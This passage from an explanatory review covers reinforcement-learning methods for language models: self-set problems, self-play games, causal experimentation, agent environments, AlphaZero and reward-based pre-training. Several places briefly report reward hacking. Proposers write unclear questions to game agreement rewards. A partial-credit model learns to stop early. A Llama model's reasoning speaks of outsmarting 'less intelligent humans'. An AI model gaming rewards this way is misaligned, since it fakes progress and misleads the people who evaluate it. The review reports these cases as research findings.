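Zhao and colleagues stress that their best model, which trained on problems it set itself, scored 50.4, while the best comparable model trained on problems written or selected by people scored 48.6. But the two models started from different versions of Qwen. With the ordinary version, training on self-set problems led to a score of only 46.8, below the 48.6 from people's problems. With the code version, self-set problems led to a score about 6 points higher than people's problems did. The self-set problems were new, but the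 base model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

Training the proposer made little difference. When only the solver learned, the average fell by 1.4 points. Not showing the proposer its earlier problems lowered the average by 3 points, so variety seems to have mattered more than rewarding the proposer for a particular level of difficulty.

The rewards cover only problems and answers, not what the model writes while reasoning. A Llama model trained this way once wrote that its aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". The researchers call for more research on the safety of such training.

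### Games as a source of problems

In a competitive game, the rules determine who wins and the opponent's skill determines the difficulty. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by having them play noughts and crosses, a three-card poker game and a simple negotiation game against themselves. It used no separate proposer, and the only reward was the result of the game. Because the opponent improves at the same rate as the player, the chance of winning, p, tends to stay near a half, where the variance p(1 − p) is largest.

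Some roles are more likely to win than others, so the method keeps a separate baseline, the average result, for each role in each game. If the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest, its baseline is +0.2, so a win has an advantage of +0.8 and a loss −1.2. Without these baselines, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning after 200 steps of training.

Self-play on all three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight mathematics and general reasoning tests from 34.0 to 44.5. Poker alone raised it to 43.4. Fine-tuning on 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7, and reward training against fixed opponents also did worse than self-play. The researchers believe the model learns habits from the games, such as working through cases and calculating expected values.

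The result is striking for such simple games, but part of the gain may come from learning to reason at length and give a clear answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, improved by only 2.0 points. Base models also made large gains from Countdown traces in Ren and colleagues' study.

### How self-set practice goes wrong

Most questions in ordinary language have no program or rulebook to check the answers. R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on agreement among a model's own answers instead of an outside check. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) explains that the proposer's reward depends on how consistently the solver answers. The solver trains on the answers its own attempts agree on.

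Training on majority-vote labels can reinforce mistakes. Suppose that five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer and three give the right one. The majority answer becomes the label, so each wrong attempt gets an advantage of +0.77 and each right one gets −1.29. Training then makes the correct answer rarer and the next vote more one-sided. More rounds of voting can't fix the error because the model's mistakes are not independent.

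The questions can also get worse. A proposer can make the solver's answers disagree by writing a hard question or an unclear one, and unclear questions are probably easier to write. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work that attributes the plateau in long self-play runs to a problem generator that hacks its reward.

Loops also stall when the proposer keeps posing problems that exercise the same skills. In *Vocabulary Dropout*, this repetition began early in training, around when the solver stopped improving, and standard measures of variety in wording failed to detect it. *R-Diverse* (2026) gives two reasons why repetition is easy to miss. Many systems check for it only within the current batch, so a proposer can return to old topics in later rounds. They also compare wording, so they can miss a problem that repeats an earlier calculation in a new story. *Dr. Zero* (2026),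 which trains models to search for information, improved substantially at first but gained little or nothing after the second round.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a study that treats collapse as the normal outcome unless a loop controls which problems enter training and ties its rewards to something real. To ground their rewards, Absolute Zero uses a computer and SPIRAL uses the rules of a game. *J-Zero* (2026) instead adds a judge to the proposer and solver, but the survey warns that a model acting as a judge is limited by its own ability.

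### Rewarding the proposer for what the solver learns

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) reward a teacher model for its student's progress on real problems. Both are copies of a Llama model with 3 billion weights, and the real problems are mathematics problems that this model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The teacher writes questions with answers, without seeing the hard problems, and the student trains on these questions for a few steps. The teacher's reward is the change in the student's score on a sample of the hard problems. When the rewards are high enough for long enough, the improved student becomes the new starting point.

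Training on the hard problems alone soon stopped helping. Adding the teacher's best questions raised pass@32 on hard MATH problems by 9.3 points over that baseline, roughly doubling the score, and by 4.2 points on a second collection. Using more compute to sample larger groups on the hard problems did not produce the same gains.

Only 33% of these useful questions had correct answers, although 63% were well posed. Other teachers, trained with the usual reward for questions that the student solves about half the time, gave correct answers 55% of the time but produced worse students and lost about 70% of the base model's variety. Wrong answers could still do harm in other setups. Here, questions that taught the student something harmful would have lowered the teacher's reward, but a loop based on agreement has no such correction.

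The trained teacher was no better than the base model at solving the hard problems, so writing useful practice questions seems to be a separate skill from answering difficult ones. This is encouraging for self-set curricula, but the hard problems were not completely out of the untrained student's reach. In fresh tests, it had about an 8% chance of solving one at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32). A model that solves a problem in 0.26% of attempts would have the same pass@32, yet would fail 128 times in a row 72% of the time. The method also needs a set of hard problems with reliable answers, and it takes a lot of compute because each reward for the teacher requires training a student.

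## What does acting and experimenting add to learning from text?

A mathematics problem normally contains everything needed to solve it. Many other problems depend on facts that nobody has written down, and the only way to learn them is to act and see what happens. Acting is especially useful for learning about causes, because different causes can produce the same observations.

Suppose a log records every minute whether a fan is running (X) and whether a vent is open (Y). Each is true half the time, and when one is true, the other is true 80% of the time. The fan's draught might push the vent open, so that X causes Y, or a switch on the vent might start the fan, so that Y causes X. Under the first explanation, the probability of both is P(X) P(Y | X) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Under the second, it is P(Y) P(X | Y), which is also 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The other three combinations also have the same probabilities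 under either explanation. A model that predicts the log therefore has the same loss whichever explanation it uses, and more entries won't show which is right.

Turning the fan on by hand distinguishes the two explanations, because it overrides whatever normally controls the fan. If the fan causes the vent to open, the vent will then be open 80% of the time. If the vent causes the fan to turn on, the vent is unaffected and will be open 50% of the time. Finding the vent open in eight of ten such trials is about seven times as probable under the first explanation as under the second. One kind of intervention may not be enough, though. If a hidden timer controls both, turning on the fan also leaves the vent at 50%, so someone has to open the vent by hand to find out whether the vent or the timer controls the fan.

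### Passing on knowledge and discovering it

*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) argues that language models are a cultural technology, like writing or print. They pass on what people have found out, but predicting text does not require checking it against the world. Children also imitate, sometimes copying steps that serve no purpose, but they experiment too.

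The psychologists tested this with problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which people associate with compasses, a teapot, whose round base can be traced, and a stove. In a separate task, participants chose the object that goes best with a compass, for which the expected answer was the ruler. The scores, in per cent, were:

| | Finding the associated object | Finding an object that does the job |
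|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

The pattern fits the argument, but the gap between GPT-4 and the children is less than two standard errors. The score also rose from 9% to 76% across three OpenAI models, which is hard to reconcile with a firm limit on what text can teach. Choosing from a list tests whether a model can reason about known objects and doesn't require it to discover anything by acting.

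A more direct test of what acting adds uses a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Some versions need one blicket and others need a combination. Four-year-olds who played with the machine worked out which objects were blickets and made it light up. Language models that received the children's results in words failed to find the rule. Unlike the children, though, the models had to learn from tests that someone else had chosen. Reinforcement learning programs that could act also struggled, even after far more training than the children had, so the ability to act isn't sufficient on its own.

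### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford, 2023) disputes the broader claim that learning from fixed data can never get beyond correlation, because fixed data can include the results of other people's interventions. Someone who reads a scientific paper, for example, can learn from experiments they didn't run. A learner could therefore pick up a general strategy of experimenting first and then using the results. It has to be able to act when it meets a new problem, but it needn't have acted during training.

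They tested this in artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, connected by a new set of causal links each time:

1. An expert program sets each variable in turn and observes what happens to the others.
2. The program receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chooses the best intervention.
3. A network learns to copy the expert's actions from recordings and never acts during training.
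4. The trained network faces new worlds and chooses its own actions.

In the training worlds, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test worlds, the strongest effect on E came from D or passed through it. A network that had memorised which variables matter would have ignored D, but the trained network earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whichever action had produced the largest E.

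The network also learned to select which variables to experiment on. In worlds with ten variables, a cue showed it which five were relevant, and it correctly experimented on sets of five that it had never seen together.

Lampinen and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. The model had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The four examples in its prompt covered only two of these properties. It could also succeed on the third, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

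This is good evidence that imitation can pass on a method of discovery as well as its results. But the expert's method was simple, the worlds were small, and the network had exactly the inputs and actions it needed. Someone also had to supply the method. The researchers expect training through action to produce more robust strategies.

### How well do current models experiment?

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, repeated the blicket test with models that could choose their own experiments. Yiu and Gopnik were both on the team. There were four objects, and the machine needed either any one of the active objects or all of them together. That gives 2⁴ × 2 = 32 possible explanations. An on/off result can at best halve the possibilities on average, so even a perfect experimenter would need about five tests. The share who identified both the objects and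 the rule, in per cent, was:

| | All active objects needed | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 92 | 100 |
| GPT-5 mini | 63 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 79 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 75 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4 | 46 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult. When it succeeded on the harder rule, it used about as many tests as adults did (10.4 against 11.2). Samiei and colleagues stress that models still fall short of the top human participants, but they define that group as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them.

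On the harder rule in the same experiment, 69% of adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of adults who watched the same tests and results. Choosing a test lets a person check the explanation they have in mind. A third group proposed tests but saw the outcomes of someone else's, and only 12% of them succeeded, possibly because some mistook those outcomes for the results of their own tests.

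Success on blicket puzzles is now weaker evidence of discovery than it was in 2023, because developers can train on them. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically checked tasks for reinforcement learning, includes a blicket puzzle in which the model reads earlier results and predicts whether a new combination will turn the light on. *CausaLab* (2026) generates a new hidden causal model for every episode to avoid memorised answers.

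*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder version of the same idea. The model has to repair a failing production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, that has about 25 controls, and it can run at most 15 experiments. The names are realistic, but the benchmark assigns causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't reveal the cause. A repair passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best known repair. For example, if output has dropped to 60 and the best known repair restores it to 100, the model has to reach 96. The model also has to explain the fault.

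GPT-6 Astra met both requirements in 43% of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 4%, but it scored up to 90% on a companion test that asks specific causal questions, where Astra scored at most 77%. Deciding what to investigate and answering a well-posed question therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

Chen and colleagues recorded every experiment, so they could see where investigations failed. The two GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the right direction about 90% of the time, but they tried a repair that worked in only about half of their investigations. In the rest, they usually had the wrong dose or lacked a second control. When any model tried a working repair, it recommended that repair 95% of the time. No model repaired more than 6% of systems with two independent causes.

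A simple program that measured which controls correlated with output, then tested them in order of correlation, repaired about 51% of systems, almost as many as the best model, Astra, at 53%. Some of the models' failures came from poor record-keeping. Each turn, a model received only the latest result and its own notes, and giving Astra the full history raised its success rate from 41% to 56%. The models learned from both text and reinforcement learning, so these tests don't show where their ability to experiment came from.

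### The case for learning from consequences

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that future AI systems will learn mostly from interacting with their environments. David Silver led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They think human text is running out as a source of improvement and can't contain discoveries nobody has made, but data from an agent's own actions gets better as the agent does. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

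They describe four changes:

- Agents would learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation.
- They would act through software, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as through conversation.
- Their rewards would come from the consequences of their actions.
- They would plan by predicting those consequences, and might develop ways of thinking unlike human language.

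The change in rewards matters most to the argument. If an expert rates a cake recipe after reading it, the reward depends on what the expert expects, whereas a rating from someone who has eaten the cake depends on the result. Silver and Sutton call the first kind of reward human prejudgement and argue that it limits how well an agent can perform, because the agent gets no credit for a strategy that the rater underestimates. They argue similarly about reasoning that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that only contact with the world could have corrected it.

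Human ratings do limit what an AI system can learn, but they can still reward work beyond the rater's own ability, because people can often recognise a good proof or design that they could not have produced. Rewards based on measured consequences have problems too. For example, an agent rewarded for a user's step count might increase the count without improving the user's health. Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that combines several measurements and changes when the user is dissatisfied. This keeps human judgement but applies it after people have seen the results.

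Silver has since acted on the idea by leaving Google DeepMind to found a company called Ineffable Intelligence, according to Kahn (2026) in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*.

### Building an environment for an agent

Most current training through action is more modest and takes place in small software environments. An environment needs a task, tools, a starting state that the system can restore, and a check of the result. For an agent that works through a computer's command line, one attempt goes like this:

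1. The system starts a sealed copy of a computer with a particular set of files, perhaps a program with a fault in it.
2. The model reads the task and writes a command.
3. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the model's prompt.
4. The model writes another command, and continues until it declares the task finished or runs out of turns.
5. Tests inspect the computer, and the model typically earns a reward of 1 only if all of them pass.
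6. The system discards the copy and starts a fresh one for the next attempt.

In the usual notation, the state s_t is everything that has happened so far, the action a_t is what the model writes in one turn, and the policy is π(a_t | s_t). The training update can be the same as for mathematics problems. The main difference is that each action brings in information the model didn't have, such as an error message.

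GRPO requires restoring the starting state because it compares several attempts at the same task. If every attempt starts from identical files, differences in reward must come from what the model did or from chance, so each group of attempts is in effect a small controlled experiment.

Tests that check whether an agent has completed its task are hard to get right. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found faults in more than 60% of a public collection of about 15,000 machine-made environments, such as weak tests or tests that didn't match the task. The researchers removed these environments, along with tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice, which left about 3,500. Models with 2 to 27 billion weights improved more from this smaller set than from the full collection, with average gains 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another.

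Partial credit can also go wrong. In another set of environments, Yao and colleagues gave half the reward for the share of tests passed and half for passing them all, so a solution that passed eight of ten tests earned 0.4. A model that started with a narrow range of skills learned to stop early, so its training scores rose while its scores on outside benchmarks fell. The same reward worked well for a model that had first learned a wider range of skills.

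### Does practice in one environment help in others?

Commercial developers are investing heavily in reinforcement learning environments. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that reinforcement learning grew from less than a quarter to more than half of Scale AI's training work in six months. The company supplies several large developers. One of its product heads told him that there is some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations".

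Yao and colleagues measured transfer directly. They divided their tasks into eight fields and gave a fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights reward training on all eight or on only two, debugging and systems. The share of about 300 new tasks solved, in per cent, was:

| Field | Before reward training | Practice in 2 fields | Practice in all 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging (in both) | 43.5 | 52.2 | 54.3 |
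| Systems (in both) | 26.2 | 46.4 | 52.4 |
| Building software | 34.4 | 45.9 | 42.6 |
| Data | 29.2 | 47.7 | 56.9 |
| Graphs | 28.1 | 53.1 | 68.8 |
| Numerical work | 45.5 | 57.6 | 69.7 |
| Security | 21.9 | 46.9 | 40.6 |
| Text | 44.4 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| All tasks | 32.3 | 49.2 | 53.9 |

Practice in only two fields raised scores by an average of 14 points in those fields and 17 points in the other six. Practice in four fields worked about as well as practice in all eight. The individual figures are uncertain because some fields had few test tasks, but the overall gain is too large to be due to chance.

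All eight fields share a command line, a harness and a style of machine-written task, so a model could learn a lot about working in this setting that would not help it elsewhere. Transfer to separately made benchmarks was smaller. Reward training on the full filtered set, with a penalty for repetition, raised the average score on four of these benchmarks from 12.5 to 19.4.

Yao and colleagues explain the transfer by distinguishing skills from behaviours. A skill is getting a single step right, such as writing a valid search command. A behaviour is a pattern across steps, such as inspecting the files first or giving up an approach that keeps failing. They propose that pre-training and fine-tuning supply the skills, and that reward training teaches the model to choose and combine them. Their proposal extends Yuan and colleagues' work, which was on combining string functions, to long tasks with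 tools.

For evidence, they had GPT-5.4 mark which of 60 skills appeared in each attempt at 589 tasks, before and after reward training. Skills that tended to appear together before training still did afterwards (correlation 0.83), but which tasks drew on similar skills changed a great deal (correlation 0.27). The model seems to be using the same skills in new combinations, though two runs of an unchanged model would also differ. This chance variation affects the second figure more because each task has only one attempt. Reward training might also have made individual steps more reliable, as Wang and colleagues found in artificial algebra, but the labels wouldn't show this because they record only whether a skill appeared, not how well the model performed it.

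Behaviours also predicted success better than skills did. Given one solved and one unsolved task, a classifier using 12 behaviours ranked the solved one higher 64% of the time before reward training and 74% after it. A classifier using the list of skills did so about 55% of the time, little better than guessing.

However, a behaviour can predict high scores without causing them. The two best predictors were checking the work before finishing and avoiding repetition. The researchers rewarded checking in one training run and penalised repetition in another. The model changed its behaviour both times, but only the penalty on repetition clearly improved its scores.

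A further comparison supports the claim that skills have to come first. The researchers fine-tuned one model on 13,600 recorded attempts covering a narrow range of skills, and another on the same number covering a wide range. The two models scored about the same after fine-tuning, but the one trained on the wider range scored much higher after reward training.

### Fields that allow few attempts

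In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Patel, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, says AI laboratories are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of varied environments, will produce a general ability to solve problems. He estimates that models need about a million times as much training data as people, but that would hardly matter if this works. A developer pays for the training once, and the finished model could then learn a new job quickly from what it reads and does in one long session.

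Patel doubts that this will be enough. He argues that a field must be not only checkable but also "grindable", meaning that a model can make many attempts from the same starting point. His evidence is that models have learned to use ordinary websites and applications more slowly than to program. It is easy to check whether an order went through, but a shop would block a thousand agents trying the same checkout, so developers have to build copies of the sites. Patel expects AI to become good at building these copies, which would remove this obstacle. He also mentions other possible causes of the slower progress, including a shortage of good visual training data.

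No one can copy an election, a court case or a new company in this way. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. With 1,000 copies running at once, that many attempts would take 37 days if each lasted ten minutes, but 5,300 years if each lasted a year. It is also hard to tell what worked from only a few attempts. If one strategy succeeds 30% of the time and another 40%, it takes roughly 350 tries of each to detect the difference reliably.

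Patel makes a strong case that current methods can't train a model directly on such work, but his case against transfer is weaker. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models may do worse on long texts if they were trained on short ones. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he calls transfer an open empirical question. Parts of these jobs, such as drafting a contract or analysing a market, also allow plenty of practice.

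The results from terminal agents partly support the laboratories, since habits like abandoning a failed approach carried over to fields the agents hadn't practised. But a model can have good working habits without knowing what persuades a particular jury, which it has to learn from text or from its few chances to act. *ACED* tests something similar by giving the model only 15 experiments on an unfamiliar system, and the best model barely beat a simple search procedure. It doesn't compare models before and after training in environments, so it can't show whether more of that training would help.

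Patel would also have models learn from their use. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to running models for customers, and this work currently does little to improve them. Training on it would give models something like the long streams of experience that Silver and Sutton describe, but it would need a different method from GRPO. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, and a customer's problem usually happens once, which leaves only one attempt.

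## Could reasoning be learned without starting from human text?

Large language models start by learning from human text, and even DeepSeek-R1-Zero began from a base model trained this way. Some researchers suspect that starting this way limits how well a model can reason later. Their main precedent is board games, where programs that started with random moves became stronger than programs that started by imitating people.

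### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned from 30 million expert moves, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. It then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had only the rules and began with random play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its training as a loop:

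1. A network looks at a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win.
2. A search program uses the network to look ahead, and produces better move probabilities, π.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. An update moves p closer to π and v closer to z, and the next games use the new network.

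AlphaGo Zero's network is trained to minimize (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a term that keeps the weights small. Here z is the game's result, v is the network's prediction of it, and π and p are the move probabilities from the search and the network. The second part of the loss is the one used in supervised fine-tuning, so the network learns by imitating its own search. This works because the search plays much better than the network alone. After 40 days of training, the network was rated 3,055 by itself and 5,185 with search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

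After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the 2016 version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) attributes this to the new training method, which it says freed the program from the limits of human knowledge. But DeepMind had also redesigned the network, and in separate tests the two main changes to it each added about 600 rating points.

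Two other comparisons are fairer. DeepMind trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. The self-taught version trained for 40 days also beat AlphaGo Master, a program with a similar design that used human games and some hand-made features, by 89 games to 11.

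Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then applied nearly the same method to other games under the name AlphaZero. The results of its 100-game matches were:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Training games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 24 million |
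| Go | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 | 0 | 40 | 21 million |

Only AlphaZero's method was general, though. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. AlphaZero shows that a system can learn without human examples, but it doesn't show that what the system learns will carry over to other problems.

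### What games provide

AlphaZero was given the complete rules and used them to work out the position after any sequence of moves, to tell when a game was over and to score the result. In Go, one side wins even if both play at random, so the program could learn from its first game. Because it played against itself, its opponent was never far too strong or too weak.

No rules decide who has won a conversation or written the better essay. In science, an experiment can settle a question, but experiments are slow and no simulator predicts all their results. Formal mathematics and programming are the closest to games, because a computer can check an attempt exactly. But a learner that starts by writing random strings of symbols would almost never produce a valid proof, and it has no opponent whose failure would count as its own success. Even AlphaProof needed a starting set of formal proofs.

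### The case for rewards from the start

In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (earlier titled *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*), Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that language models should be trained with rewards from the start, as AlphaZero was. They think that learning to predict text leads a model to a local minimum, where small changes can't improve it even though much better solutions exist. In their view, most text gives the results of people's reasoning without the steps, so the model learns correlations between tokens, and later reward training starts with a model that relies on them.

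Their first evidence comes from two deliberately strange programming languages. BF, as its name is usually shortened, has only eight commands, and a Befunge program runs in any direction across a grid. The prompts explained all the rules and included worked examples. The share of correct programs, in per cent, was:

| Task | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| BF: print two letters (ten examples) | 13 | 65 |
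| BF: copy five characters | 0 | 95 |
| BF: sort five items | 0 | 1 |
| Befunge: print two letters (ten examples) | 100 | 93 |
| Befunge: Fibonacci numbers | 0 | 0 |
| Befunge: factorials | 0 | 0 |

These 2024 models could easily solve the same tasks in Python, so their skill was clearly tied to familiar languages. The results don't show that text pre-training caused this. Improbable AI, the research group behind the paper, takes o1's lead as a sign that learning to reason from scratch is valuable, but o1 learned from text first and from rewards afterwards, so its lead better supports the usual order of training.

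The second test used Go on a small board. One program learned only from self-play. Another first learned to copy games by 100 top players, then trained with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the play it had copied. The self-taught program won every game against a program trained only by copying. Against the program trained both ways, it won 66% of games at a penalty strength of 0.1 and 92% at 0.5.

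The penalty seems to matter more here than the imitation. Suppose that the copied policy plays a winning move 1% of the time, and that a win earns 1 and a loss 0. In a game of one move, the best balance between reward and a penalty of strength λ gives that move a probability of

0.01·e^(1/λ) / (0.01·e^(1/λ) + 0.99)

which is 99.6% for λ = 0.1 but only 7% for λ = 0.5. Han and colleagues accept that both programs could end up playing equally well without the penalty, given unlimited training. They argue that language models need it, because otherwise they drift into gibberish that still earns rewards. However, DAPO trains language models without it.

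In the third test, a language model with 1.5 billion weights had to pick which of four vectors was perpendicular to a given one. The base model got 89% of the test questions right. It got 93% after reward training alone, but 80% when it was fine-tuned on answers before reward training. The fine-tuning examples contained no working, so the model stopped writing out steps that reward training could have improved. This is a good argument against copying bare answers, but both versions started from the same text-trained model, so the test doesn't show whether reasoning can be learned without human text.

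### Three proposals and the problem of the first reward

Han and colleagues make three proposals:

- Train models to reason by reinforcement learning from scratch, instead of by predicting text.
- Start with artificial tasks that use only a few symbols, and make them gradually richer. To move to language, keep the middle layers of the network and replace those that handle input and output.
- Let the reasoning network see only a short stretch of text at a time, and give it a separate memory that it learns to read and write. With fewer tokens in view, it has fewer accidental correlations to exploit.

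They give no experimental results for the memory design. They also discuss the view that knowledge and reasoning can't be separated. For example, someone who pours very hot coffee into a porcelain cup rather than a metal one may be reasoning about heat or just following habit. They reply that a system may store its conclusions as knowledge, as long as it can also reason without relying on them.

The main objection to reinforcement learning from scratch is that a model that never succeeds never receives a reward. Han and colleagues themselves call this approach infeasible in ordinary language, whose vocabulary they put at about 40,000 tokens. An untrained model choosing tokens at random would write a particular five-token answer about once in 10²³ attempts, far more than any training run could make. Pretraining on human text solves this problem by making sensible attempts likely before reinforcement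 learning begins.

The second proposal is meant to avoid this problem by using a small alphabet. With ten symbols, a random five-symbol answer is right once in 100,000 attempts, which is often enough for a large training run to find some successes. It is unclear whether anything learned in such a small setting would help with language. Several experiments have tested parts of this idea, though mostly with prediction instead of rewards.

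### Learning from invented languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a small Transformer from scratch on invented languages, with no ordinary text. In one of these languages, described in Scientific American's *New Training Method Helps AI Generalize like People Do*, "dax" stands for a red dot and "fep" triples whatever comes before it, so "dax fep" means three red dots. Each training problem gave a few phrases with their meanings, and the network had to produce the meaning of another. Every problem used a newly generated grammar, so the network could not rely on remembering old ones and had to learn how to work out a new grammar from examples.

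Lake and Baroni gave the same test to 25 people, who saw 14 examples, then interpreted 10 new phrases and got 80.7% right. The network from the best training run, with its weights frozen, got 100% right when it always chose its most likely answer and 82.4% when it sampled. GPT-4 scored 58%. Lake and Baroni had mixed typical human mistakes into the network's training answers at about the human rate, so the close match between 82.4% and the human score is less impressive than it looks.

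The perfect score shows that a network can learn to infer and combine rules without human text. On two standard benchmarks, the method also brought errors below 1% on tests with new words or new combinations of words. But it failed on longer sequences, and the computer scientist Ruslan Salakhutdinov told Scientific American that it doesn't automatically handle kinds of generalisation it hasn't practised. The method also avoids the problem of the first reward, because every training question came with an answer to copy.

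Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, took a similar approach with a model of 300 million weights and 150 billion training tokens. Each training sequence came from a new random program, which updated a few dozen linked hidden quantities and printed one of 256 symbols at each step. The trained model then read Wikipedia in six languages it had never seen. At first it needed 8 bits to predict each byte, no better than guessing, but after a million bytes it needed 0.9 to 2.4.

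The same model learned from examples in its prompt to count and to estimate the size of a sum, but its results on prime numbers suggest that this is far from general reasoning. It had apparently learned the simplest regularities in the primes but not the rule that defines them. After a million symbols, it needed 0.28 bits per number to predict which numbers are prime. A predictor using only the frequency of primes at that point would need 0.37 bits. One that also ruled out even numbers would need about 0.30, and one that also ruled out multiples of 3 would need about 0.25.

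### Abstract data before text

Artificial data can also prepare a model to learn from text. In *Procedural Pretraining*, models briefly practised simple operations, such as sorting symbols or removing duplicates, before they saw any text. After 2.1 million tokens of this practice, a model needed 45% less web text to reach the same loss as a model without the practice, a saving of nearly 300 million tokens. The savings were 33% for code and 14% for informal mathematics, and models with up to 1.3 billion weights still benefited. In tests on small algorithmic tasks, shuffling the practice sequences removed the benefit, so their structure mattered.

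Loss and reasoning don't always improve together. In a follow-up, *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) had models practise with a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. After reading "add A, add B, remove, add C", the model has to write that A and C are left. This practice took up about 1% of the training tokens and did not improve the loss on text, but after fine-tuning it raised scores by up to 3.9 points on questions that require several facts.

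The gains were limited to questions where each step depends on the one before, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. Questions that compare separate facts showed no consistent improvement. Models that practiced with a queue, where the first item added is the first removed, answered questions worse than models with no practice. Mixing the stack data into the text worked much less well than training on it first, and adding it afterwards had no benefit.

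These results support the idea that a model can learn useful habits of reasoning before it knows any facts. The effects are small, though, and were found in models with 135 and 360 million weights. It is also hard to predict which artificial tasks will help, since a queue fails where a stack works. Both studies use abstract data to supplement text, and train on it by prediction.

### Rewards during pre-training

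Another approach still uses human text but trains the model to reason before predicting it. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes a chain of thought before predicting the next token of an ordinary document, and earns a reward if the prediction is right. Any document then becomes a long series of problems with known answers. *RLP* (2025) also rewards reasoning before each token. On a base model with 1.7 billion weights, it did 17% better than further ordinary pre-training.

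Rewards are much easier to earn for predicting the next token than for solving a mathematics problem, since even a weak model often predicts correctly. But an untrained model could earn its first rewards by guessing common words, which takes no reasoning. The correct tokens also come from human writing, and *RLP*'s model had learned from text before the rewards began.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) tested how much text a model needs before ordinary reinforcement learning works. The researchers trained a model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy on school mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. The copy trained on only 4 billion tokens of text improved from about 2% to 18% on GSM8K. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone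 worked about as well as fine-tuning on one worked solution per problem and then applying reinforcement learning.

Four billion tokens is less than 1/7,000 of the 30 trillion used for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, so the first successes can come from surprisingly little text. But between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve at all, and the reported scores exclude those runs.

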